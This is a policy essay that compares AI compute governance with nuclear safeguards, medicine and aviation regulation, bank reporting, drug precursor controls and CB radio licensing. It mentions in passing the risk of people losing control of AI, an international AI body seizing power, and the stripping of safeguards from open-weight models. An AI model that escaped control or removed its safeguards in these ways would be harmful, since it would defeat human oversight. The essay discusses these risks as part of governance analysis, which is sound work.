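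However, her argument is about misuse by criminals and terrorists. She says it doesn't apply to frontier targets or to the danger of people losing control of AI, which is Barnett and Scher's main worry. An adaptation buffer helps when the first developer to reach a capability is reasonably safe and the danger comes from those who get it later. If the first system could itself cause a catastrophe, there would be no buffer, and only a rule that applied before training would help. The choice between the two strategies depends more on whether that danger is real than on the exact rate of algorithmic progress.

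Toner's and Barnett's positions overlap in practice. Toner supports keeping new frontier models private for months or years before open equivalents appear, and thinks export controls are a realistic way to limit how many actors can build the largest clusters. Barnett's immediate recommendations are much more limited than the treaty. They include tracking existing chips, keeping chipmaking concentrated, developing ways to monitor chips, and requiring developers to report capabilities and incidents. A government could do all of this without deciding whether it will ever want to halt AI development.

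One of those recommendations would burden people who have done nothing dangerous. Barnett would have the government limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and steer these buyers towards the cloud, so that fewer chip owners need tracking later. A university that wanted 50 chips of its own would have to rent them from a large provider and accept that provider's terms, prices and record-keeping.

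## Nuclear licensing and safeguards compared

For decades, nuclear regulators have had to decide how much to demand of small owners of radioactive material. An American company that wants to run a power reactor needs permission before it starts building. A hospital that treats cancer with radioactive material needs a simpler licence, and a family needs none for a smoke detector, although many contain a little radioactive americium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. People who want a similar inspectorate for AI, including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, have cited it as a model.

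### From reactors to smoke detectors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) supervises about 95 power reactors in the United States. The newest are at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, whose owners went through these steps:

1. In March 2008 they applied for licences to build and run two reactors, and described the design, the site, the possible accidents and their emergency plans.
2. NRC staff reviewed the application for nearly four years at the owners' expense, and an independent committee of experts gave its own opinion.
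3. After a hearing, the commissioners voted in February 2012 to grant the licences.
4. During construction, inspectors checked the first reactor against about 400 tests and criteria listed in its licence.
5. In August 2022 the NRC confirmed that the reactor had met them all, and the owners could load the fuel.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally keeps at least two inspectors at each plant, and the people who operate the controls need personal licences. The owner needs approval for any change that would make accidents noticeably more likely or more harmful, or create a new kind of accident. AI laws need a similar test for when an updated model counts as a new one. But a reactor's owner can compare each change with an approved safety analysis, while AI developers have no equally complete analysis to use.

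A licence to train an AI model could involve the same early steps, but step 4 would be much harder to copy because nobody can yet write 400 tests that would show that a model is safe.

Far more organisations hold radioactive materials for medicine, industry or research, under roughly 18,000 licences. State governments issue nearly nine in ten of them under agreements with the NRC. A hospital must show that it has trained staff and safe storage, but no inspector works on site, and inspections may be years apart. Owners of some devices, such as tritium exit signs, get a licence automatically and have only a few duties. For smoke detectors, the regulated parties are the companies that make and distribute them.

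The NRC also keeps a register of the most dangerous radioactive sources, such as the cobalt in some radiotherapy machines. Anyone who makes, transfers or receives one must report its serial number by the end of the next working day. A register of AI chips could work much the same way, though it would have millions of entries instead of tens of thousands.

The lighter rules are easier to evade. In a test reported in 2016, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, invented a company and applied for three licences. They got one, and two suppliers then agreed to sell them radioactive material. Each order was too small for the register, but the combined amount was classed as dangerous. A developer could use the same method by splitting an order for chips among several cloud providers.

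### How inspectors count nuclear material

International safeguards are the technical measures that the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. They bind governments first, which agree to declare their nuclear material and then make their power companies and laboratories keep records and admit inspectors. NTI summarizes the purpose as "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material.

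A *significant quantity* is roughly the amount of nuclear material that could make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Some critics think the 8 kg figure is too high, and the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium. Whether detection is timely depends on how quickly a country could turn the material into a weapon. For highly enriched uranium, the goal is to detect a diversion within one month (IAEA, 2025).

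Inspectors start with the operator's accounts:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Inspectors can easily account for the fuel at an ordinary reactor because it comes in numbered assemblies that they can count. Plutonium in liquid or powder form is much harder to account for. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from used fuel, and its measurements are accurate to 1%. The error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so a thief could take enough for a bomb without the accounts showing a clear loss.

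Inspectors therefore also take samples, put seals on containers and install cameras. If a seal is intact and the camera shows that nobody opened the container, inspectors don't need to measure its contents again. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how the agency decides where to spend most effort. Analysts work out the routes by which a country could get a weapon and estimate how long each would take. Countries with short routes, or with separated plutonium, get more frequent and thorough inspections.

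Countries with very little nuclear material can sign a "small quantities protocol", which suspends most of the usual duties. The original version excused them from making an initial report on their material and suspended the IAEA's right to check, so the agency could not tell whether a country's quantities were small. In 2005 the agency's board approved a stricter text, but 13 countries still had the old one in force in June 2025, and the IAEA says it can no longer draw any conclusion about them. An exemption for small AI clusters could easily repeat this mistake by removing the reports and checks needed to confirm that a cluster is small.

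### Searching for what nobody declared

Accounting works only for material that inspectors know about. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, where they had regularly checked declared material.

The IAEA responded with the *Additional Protocol*, which its board approved in 1997. Countries that accept it must also report on uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment, and research that involves no nuclear material, so many more businesses and laboratories have to supply information. Inspectors can also ask for "complementary access" to places that ordinary inspections don't cover. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* explains that they can enter within 24 hours, and sometimes within two. They used this access 183 times in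 2018, in about 6% of that year's verifications.

The wider access changes what the IAEA can conclude. In 2023 it found that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 74 countries, but for another 107 it could conclude this only about the material they had declared (IAEA). In June 2025, 28 years after the board's decision, 47 of the 191 countries with safeguards agreements had still not brought the protocol into force. An AI inspectorate that took that long to close a loophole would be useless, because the computing power needed for a given model falls so quickly.

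Even with better access, inspectors may need many years to establish what happened. The IAEA concluded that three undeclared sites in Iran had been part of a structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, but still could not say whether the material used there remained outside safeguards.

### A small budget and a need for consent

Nuclear safeguards cost surprisingly little. In 2023 the IAEA had 848 safeguards staff and €190 million, including €28 million in voluntary contributions, to cover 1,367 nuclear facilities and other locations holding nearly 236,000 significant quantities of nuclear material. That is about €139,000 per location, or roughly €800 per significant quantity. The same budget would buy only about 5,000 AI chips with their servers.

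On that budget, IAEA inspections are brief. Staff spent 14,302 days in the field, an average of ten and a half per location, whereas the NRC's resident inspectors are at their plants all year. Much of the IAEA's monitoring is automatic. In 2025 the agency maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

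The IAEA's funding is also insecure. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allocates €171.4 million to nuclear verification for 2026, within a total that member states refused to raise even for inflation. The EU complained in a statement that countries had yet to pay €124.2 million of the agency's 2025 dues, nearly a third of what they owed.

Inspectors also depend on the consent of the country they inspect, as Iran shows. Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and a second conflict lasted from February to April 2026. Iran called normal safeguards "legally untenable" in a letter quoted by IAEA (2026). The agency stopped all verification there after 28 February 2026, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2026).

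*Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% before the conflict. That is about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kg that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines as a significant quantity. In late June, Iran had still not told the IAEA how much had survived or where it was, and the two sides disagreed about whether an interim peace accord let inspectors in. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of such material within one month, but nearly four months had passed since verification stopped.

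### The argument of 1946 for a single owner

In early 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the *Acheson–Lilienthal Report* concluded that "there is no prospect of security" in a system that relies on inspection and police methods (quoted in Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024, *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*). Technical advisers led by David Lilienthal, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, wrote the report for a committee on how to control the bombs, led by Dean Acheson of the State Department.

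Their main reason was that mines, enrichment plants and reactors can help produce either electricity or bombs. If every country could run them for peaceful purposes, an inspector who found an enrichment plant would have to prove what its owners intended. If only an international authority could run them, any national enrichment plant would be a violation, and the inspector would only have to show that it existed.

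The advisers also worried about national rivalry, because a government with its own plants would want to get as close to a bomb as the rules allowed and would distrust neighbours that did the same. They doubted that good scientists would spend their careers as inspectors. They thought an authority that did its own research could attract better people, who would know what to look for.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium and run the dangerous plants itself. The authority would spread these plants among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would be warned and would still have plants on theirs. Countries could still do safer work, such as making isotopes for medicine, under the authority's licence. The boundary between safe and dangerous work depended partly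 on "denaturing" plutonium to make it unsuitable for bombs. Physicists soon warned that this gave limited protection, so the boundary was less firm than the government's advisers had hoped.

Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added punishments that no country could veto, and the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and wouldn't give up its veto. A UN commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not pass the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

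### Three international regimes for AI

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager revive the monopoly as one of several options for AI. The table compares it with two others.

| Regime | Who may build the most powerful systems | What others must watch |
|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation | A few leading countries | Goods on their way to everyone else |
| Verified limits | Countries and firms, up to an agreed limit | What each large data centre is doing |
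| International monopoly | One international body | Whether anyone else is gathering the means |

Non-proliferation is the easiest to set up, because the leading powers keep their advantage and can often impose controls without anyone's consent. US export controls on chips are an example. But it does nothing about accidents or arms races among the leaders.

Verified limits would address those dangers, and the proposed agreement with a 16-chip limit is a strict version. Emery-Xu and colleagues looked for a case of major powers agreeing to such limits on developing a powerful military technology with no substitute, and found none. The major powers gave up biological weapons by treaty in the 1970s, but they already had nuclear weapons, which were more useful. The treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it on a large scale. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences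 once the technology began to look workable.

They argue that a monopoly would need less invasive monitoring, because nobody would have to examine a country's training runs to tell permitted systems from forbidden ones. But countries would give up some sovereignty to a body that a state might capture or that might seize power itself, and poorer countries in particular might not trust it. They suggest that the body could put its data centres somewhere vulnerable, so that any major power could destroy them if the body misbehaved. They conclude that it is too soon to say which regime is most feasible.

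The claim about monitoring is right only if the monopoly is very broad. Large clusters run finished models for hospitals and banks as well as training new ones. If other companies could keep clusters for running models, inspectors would have to check that nobody was using them for training, and a monopoly is supposed to avoid such intrusive checks. If the international body owned those clusters too, inspections would be simple, but every bank and hospital that wanted a large model would have to get it from one supplier. The regime would then regulate only one party but still block an enormous amount of lawful activity. Emery-Xu and colleagues also accept that a monopoly on the most advanced systems would not be enough if fairly modest AI could help someone make a biological weapon, and that some global verification would then be necessary.

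### Uranium and AI chips

Uranium ore is common, but enriched uranium and plutonium are scarce because making them takes large, specialised plants. Advanced chips are scarce for a similar reason, and their supply is even more concentrated because of ASML's monopoly on EUV machines. The important difference is that a significant quantity of plutonium hardly changes. A comparable unit for AI might be the number of H100s that can perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, which is about

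10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 million seconds) ≈ 32,000 chips.

At 32,000 chips per unit, Microsoft's chips, equivalent to 3.5 million H100s, would amount to about 109 units. If better methods cut the computing needed for the same model 10-fold in a year, the unit would fall to 3,200 chips, and Microsoft would own more than a thousand units without buying more chips. Inspections every three months could also come too late, because someone who diverted 100,000 chips could finish the original run in 29 days.

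Chips are easier to count than plutonium, because each has a serial number and none is left behind in a plant's pipes, but they are harder to find once they are missing from the records. Enriching uranium leaves tiny particles on floors and equipment, and inspectors collect dust samples for a network of laboratories to analyse. The IAEA and its partners are even learning to date individual uranium particles. Dust from a data centre would not show what anyone had trained there. Even work with radioactive material can escape detection, as it did when South Africa built nuclear weapons without anyone finding out.

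The nuclear analogy is weakest on copying. An inventory can reveal that 8 kg of plutonium has been taken from a store, but it can't reveal that a model has been copied, because the original is still there. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a London think tank, argued in 2023 that the nuclear model won't work for AI, partly because safeguards depend on physical material that inspectors can measure and track. Their objection holds for finished models but has less force against controls on large training runs, which need physical chips.

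Civilian use is harder to regulate for AI than for nuclear power. A power station needs uranium enriched to about 5%, while weapons usually need about 90%, so an inspector can measure how close a country's material is to military use. No measurement of an H100 chip could show how close it is to military use. Few people handle nuclear fuel, and the public gets the benefit as electricity, which nobody can turn into a bomb. Similarly, customers who buy access to a model over the internet never receive the model itself. But a model's answers can be dangerous in a way that electricity can't, so an AI regulator would have to consider what customers receive as well as the facilities that run the model.

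Military secrecy may be the hardest obstacle. The IAEA's full inspections apply to countries that have promised not to have nuclear weapons. In the five recognised nuclear powers, it checks only selected facilities. That group includes the United States and China, so the precedent is weakest for the two countries that lead in AI. The United States and Russia allowed each other up to 18 inspections a year under their last nuclear arms treaty, which expired in February 2026. Inspections of cyberweapons may be harder to agree on because, unlike a missile that has been counted, a cyberweapon can lose its value as soon as the other side learns how it works.

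For now, private companies do most of the advanced AI work, which makes inspection easier. Google and Anthropic can't refuse an inspector by citing national sovereignty, and a government might welcome an outside body that could assure rival states that the government's companies were obeying the rules. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that this opportunity will last, because governments will want to develop the technology themselves once they see how powerful it has become.

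## Lessons from medicines, aviation, banking, drug precursors and radio

Nuclear regulators can pay close attention to each power plant because there are few of them. Many other risky products are more like AI, with a handful of makers and millions of users. The United States has regulated different actors in different industries. It regulates both the makers of medicines and the doctors who prescribe them, and in aviation it regulates everyone from the designer to the pilot. To prevent money laundering, it relies mainly on rules for banks. It has tried to control the ingredients of methamphetamine at both ends of the supply chain, and it stopped licensing the users of one kind of radio after millions of them ignored the requirement.

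### Medicines

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves around 50 new drugs a year. A company tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals, then asks the FDA for permission to try it on people. If the trials go well, the company submits the results, and the FDA usually decides within about a year. Its approval covers particular uses, so a company with a drug for epilepsy can't promote it for migraine until it has shown the FDA evidence that it works for that too.

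The country's roughly one million licensed doctors, however, may prescribe an approved drug for other purposes, known as *off-label* use, and they answer to state licensing boards and the courts if they do it carelessly. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford estimated in 2006 that 21% of the use of 160 common drugs was off-label, and that nearly three-quarters of this off-label use had little or no scientific support. The limit on uses therefore restrains the seller much more than the doctor. But off-label prescribing also lets doctors treat children and cancer patients with drugs that no company has tested on them.

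The FDA can impose stricter conditions on individual drugs, and for a few dangerous ones these conditions extend to patients. Thalidomide, which caused birth defects in thousands of babies around 1960, went on sale in the United States in 1998 for a complication of leprosy. Doctors, pharmacies and patients must enrol in a safety programme, and women who could become pregnant must take regular pregnancy tests.

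A similar law could let a developer sell a general-purpose model for tutoring and programming but forbid it to advertise the model for diagnosis until it had evidence for that use. That would bind only a few developers and would be fairly easy to enforce, because advertisements are public. The rest of the system for regulating medicines would be harder to copy. It works because patients get prescription drugs through trained people who can lose their livelihoods for misusing them. A hospital that uses AI already employs such people, but most deployers don't.

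Drug trials can miss rare dangers, just as tests of AI models can. A trial of 3,000 patients may not reveal a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, even though it would harm 20,000 people if 20 million later took the drug. Drug makers therefore have to keep reporting harm after approval, and AI developers would need the same duty.

### Aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) places duties at several points in the chain.

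| Certificate | Holder | What the FAA checks | Nearest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Designer | Whether the design is safe | Tests of a model before release |
| Production | Manufacturer | Whether the factory follows the design | Checks that the model on sale is the one tested |
| Airworthiness | Owner of each aircraft | Whether this aircraft matches the design and is fit to fly | Checks on each installed system |
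| Operating | Airline | Maintenance, training and procedures | Duties on deployers |
| Pilot | Pilot | Skill, knowledge and health | Licences for people who supervise AI, which hardly exist |

The FAA regulates the few companies that design large airliners and the several dozen American airlines that fly them, and it also licenses more than 800,000 pilots, including students. From February 2009 until a collision over Washington in January 2025, American passenger airlines carried passengers on more than ten billion journeys without an accident that killed more than one passenger.

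Several layers of duties help only if they fail independently. Suppose a designer misses one serious fault in 100, and airlines and pilots catch nine-tenths of those missed. One serious fault in 1,000 then goes uncaught. But if the airlines and pilots rely on a manual that omits the faults the designer missed, they catch none of them, and one in 100 still goes uncaught.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software that pushed the nose down. Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manual, and Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf had done much of the certification work. AI deployers depend on the developer's documents as pilots depended on Boeing's manual, so a rule that binds both developers and deployers may protect people less than it appears to unless somebody independent checks those documents.

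Aviation also has an independent investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board, which identifies the layer that failed and publishes its findings. Crashes are hard to hide, and flight recorders preserve the evidence. When software wrongly rejects a job applicant, there is no obvious sign of the error. AI has a similar chain of companies but lacks this flow of evidence to the people who could fix the fault. Mandatory incident reports and investigative powers, which Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI has called for, would provide some of that evidence.

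### Banking

Know-your-customer rules require American banks to identify their customers and to look for the people who own or control corporate ones. Banks must also watch for unusual transactions. They send two main kinds of report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. A *cash report* covers anyone who deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. A *suspicious activity report* covers transactions that suggest a crime.

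FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts about 335,000 institutions and other filers, which submitted 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (about 13,000 a day) and 21.5 million cash reports that year. FinCEN also imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties that year, so a bank that is unsure about a customer has a good reason to file a report.

#### How useful the reports are

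The narrowest measure is how often investigators contact the bank about a report. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 banks by their trade association, the Bank Policy Institute, found that they reviewed about 16 million automated alerts in 2017 and filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to follow-up questions. If that rate held for all 19, they reviewed about 625 alerts for each report that led to questions. The banks employed 14,000 people and spent $2.4 billion on this and their other anti-money-laundering work.

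The survey probably understates the reports' value, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without telling the bank. IRS criminal investigators searched it in 94% of their cases in 2025 (IRS, 2026). Almost 89% of their investigations had a report on the main subject, but only 11.7% began with one. The 89% figure is weak evidence that the reports helped, since a business owner suspected of tax fraud may well have deposited $10,000 in cash at some point.

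Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, argues against the system for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He estimates that a year's reports started only about 275 tax investigations, and says police who already have a suspect should get a warrant for the bank's records. The estimate is based on an average of earlier years' totals and apparently counts only investigations that began with a suspicious activity report. Including those that began with other kinds of report would raise it to about 308. It also excludes other agencies' investigations. In 2025 the FBI arrested 5,957 people with links to the reports, though nobody has published how many it would have caught without them. A warrant is also of limited use to an investigator who doesn't know which banks a suspect uses.

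FinCEN's own evidence is weak too. In its survey, 91% of users called the data valuable, but FinCEN warns that low response rates may make the results less useful. The US Government Accountability Office has asked FinCEN for more reliable surveys and the Justice Department for a way to collect government-wide data on investigation outcomes. More than fifty years after Congress created the system, the government still can't calculate what it achieves. A government that made cloud providers report on customers could avoid this problem by recording from the start what each report led to.

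#### A threshold that nobody adjusted

The $10,000 threshold for cash reports dates from 1972. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) calculates that, adjusted for inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and that a threshold that high would have cut the number of reports by at least 90%. Police used FinCEN's search portal to open only about 5.4% of the cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023. However, nearly half of tax investigators' new cases in 2025 involved someone with a cash report for less than $20,000, so a higher threshold would have removed records that they may have used.

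A fixed compute threshold ages much faster, because the largest training runs grow more in eighteen months than prices did in that half-century.

The Treasury now accepts some of the criticism. In April 2026 its officials complained that regulators too often judged banks by their volume of procedures and reports, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026). The proposed reforms would focus banks on higher-risk customers. In November FinCEN also proposed that banks stop re-verifying a company's owners each time it opens another account. The change would affect 14,554 institutions and about 5.46 million account openings a year, according to Gayed's *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times* (2026).

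Another reform may make customer checks less reliable. In August FinCEN permanently exempted American companies from reporting their owners to the government, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Investigators who suspect that a shell company lied to its bank, or to a cloud provider, will have one fewer record to check its answers against.

#### Asking about named suspects

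Investigators can also start with a suspect and ask banks for matching records. In fiscal 2025, agencies sent 1,065 such requests through FinCEN, covering 6,883 people and companies. Banks and other institutions found 64,259 matches, or about nine per suspect. A government could similarly require cloud providers to say whether a named company had rented their chips. Providers would have to search their records, but they wouldn't have to report customers nobody suspected.

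Checks on bank payments are feasible because large sums usually pass through licensed firms that already record every payment. Large training runs on rented chips also pass through firms that keep records. Ordinary conversations with a chatbot are much harder to judge, and no firm records the use of a model on a user's own computer, just as no bank records cash that is never deposited.

### Methamphetamine

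Makers of methamphetamine have often started from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also ingredients of cold and asthma medicines. Two popular claims about these chemicals need correcting: that nine factories made the world's supply, and that American officials tried to supervise those factories in the 1980s.

Supply was certainly concentrated, but the figure of nine is one newspaper's count of the largest factories, published in a series in *The Oregonian*. In *Lobbyists and loopholes*, Suo (2004) writes that nine factories made "the bulk" of the ingredients. Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable* omits that qualification and says "just nine factories worldwide" produced both chemicals. The count dates from 2004, so it doesn't establish how many factories existed twenty years earlier, though Suo writes that the main pseudoephedrine producers at that earlier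 time were in Germany and Czechoslovakia.

The plan of the 1980s also extended far beyond factories, as Gene Haislip, an official at the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), proposed in 1985 that everyone who handled the chemicals, through to the final use, should register and report each transaction. He was building on an earlier success against methaqualone, the active ingredient of the sedative Quaalude. Colombian traffickers had been buying about 90% of the world's methaqualone powder, and Haislip persuaded the producing countries to cut off the supply. Congress banned the prescription version, which only one American company made, and by 1984 the drug had all but disappeared from the United States.

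Pseudoephedrine was much harder to regulate because it was the leading ingredient in a $3 billion market for cold medicine. DEA officials also remembered being overwhelmed by paperwork from reports on another chemical. Haislip settled for requiring companies to keep records, and the drug industry, with help from the White House, won an exemption for finished medicines. Traffickers then switched to whatever each law did not cover.

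| In force from | What the rule covered | What traffickers turned to |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Bulk powder | Ephedrine pills |
| 1994 | Ephedrine pills | Pseudoephedrine pills |
| 1997 | Pseudoephedrine pills, except in blister packs | Blister packs |
| 2006 | Retail sales of both | Many small purchases, and imports made from other chemicals |

Within months of the first drug precursor rule, a Pittsburgh company that had been shipping barrels of powder to a trafficker was shipping pills instead. Hugh McManus, a San Diego prosecutor, had warned Congress that this would happen and wanted the DEA to be able to add substitutes to the list without a new law. AI regulators face the same problem. For example, Nvidia designed slower chips that fell just outside the first export controls. The European Commission has the kind of flexibility McManus wanted, because it can designate models that fall below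 its compute threshold.

#### Controls on suppliers

In the mid-1990s the DEA took action against pill makers and cut off overseas suppliers that had delivered 170 tonnes of ephedrine to Mexican cartels in under two years. The economists Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia found that amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half. But the price of methamphetamine returned to its old level within four months, and most of the other effects faded within eighteen.

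Controls on drug precursors are a good example of rules that bind few parties and barely affect anyone else, since ordinary patients hardly noticed them. The controls had a temporary effect because traffickers could switch ingredients.

#### Identity checks at the pharmacy

The 2006 law put the burden on buyers. Anyone buying medicine containing pseudoephedrine must ask for it at the counter, show photo identification and sign a log, and may buy no more than 9 grams in 30 days. The cartels' 170 tonnes equal nearly 19 million monthly allowances, so the limit makes it very difficult to supply a large operation from pharmacies. But a small laboratory that uses 90 grams a month needs only ten buyers.

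The number of methamphetamine laboratories and related sites that police found fell from about 24,000 in 2004 to about 7,000 in 2007. Some states had already restricted sales, so the federal law doesn't explain the whole drop. The number then rose to about 15,000 in 2010 as groups of buyers pooled their purchases. Meanwhile, Mexican producers switched to a method that needs neither ephedrine nor pseudoephedrine. By the early 2020s, more than 30,000 Americans a year were dying of overdoses involving methamphetamine and similar stimulants.

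The pharmacy checks probably did reduce fires and poisonings in home laboratories, but they placed a small burden on tens of millions of people with colds. Neither the checks nor the controls on suppliers stopped the drug. The comparison still favours acting upstream first, because supplier controls achieved a large but brief reduction while burdening bystanders much less. The United States now uses both kinds of control. The DEA set limits on the national supply of the two chemicals for 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *DEA Caps Ephedrine Quotas* (2026).

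Chip controls are more likely to last than precursor controls, because advanced chips also come from a few factories and building a substitute for them is much harder than changing a drug recipe. But a diverted chip can keep working for years, while a tonne of diverted ephedrine makes a limited amount of methamphetamine. A published model is even harder to control, because people can copy it without returning to any supplier.

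### Citizens' band radio

Citizens' band (CB) is a set of radio channels that the American public can use for short-range conversations. In the 1970s every operator needed a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). GAO's *Actions Taken or Needed to Curb Widespread Abuse of the Citizens Band* (1975) describes a licensing system close to collapse. The number of licences had risen from 1.1 million to 1.5 million in six months, covering almost 6 million transmitters. An examiner spent about two minutes on each application. Truck drivers used the radios to warn one another about police speed checks, and nearly 57% of the truck operators the FCC inspected had no licence.

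The FCC had planned 13 travelling enforcement teams but could afford only four. Many users gave false names such as "Bootlegger" on the air, and it could take an hour to locate one of them. In fiscal 1974 the FCC issued 1,159 fines, roughly one for every thousand licences, and it routinely cut them from $100 to $25. It could not fine unlicensed users, only send them warning letters or refer the worst cases for prosecution, so getting a licence made a person easier to punish. A register of AI users or chip owners would have the same perverse effect if officials could penalise only the people on it.

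Lower fees didn't get most CB radio users to take out licences. The FCC cut the price of a five-year licence from $20 to $4 in 1975 and received 4.8 million applications the next year, but according to the magazine history *Rebel Convoys*, no more than half of users had a licence. In September 1982 the FCC was preparing to abandon individual licences as soon as a bill became law (Mayer, 1982, *FCC Ready to Set Aside CB License Requirement*, *Washington Post*), and it dropped them the following year.

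Since then, anyone has been able to use a CB radio that meets the technical rules. The FCC relies on approving each transmitter model before manufacturers sell it, which it already did in the 1970s. Approval limits a radio's power and channels without requiring the FCC to know who owns it. The FCC (2010) explains that it treats most personal radios this way because there are so many of them.

Equipment approval has limits too. In 1975 the FCC considered requiring new transmitters to identify themselves automatically, but expected it to take six to eight years before most radios in use had the feature. Owners can also modify their radios. CommLawBlog describes a man who gave up an illegal amplifier after a visit from the FCC and was using another a few months later. The FCC held that the general permission didn't cover his overpowered radio and proposed a $15,000 fine for operating without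 a licence. Users therefore still have legal duties, but officials enforce them only when something goes wrong.

Approving radio equipment worked well enough because the radios came from identifiable manufacturers, most owners didn't modify them, and a modified radio was mainly a nuisance to people nearby. AI chips with built-in location checks share the first two features. Open-weight models don't, since one person can remove a model's safeguards and give the altered copy to everyone else. The FCC could also tolerate a good deal of illegal radio use, but a government could not be as tolerant of models that help people make biological weapons.

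The FCC lets people use low-power walkie-talkies without a licence but still requires one for a more powerful, longer-range service. An AI rule could similarly leave ordinary chatbot users alone and require vetting for people who want the riskiest capabilities, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do for hacking tools.
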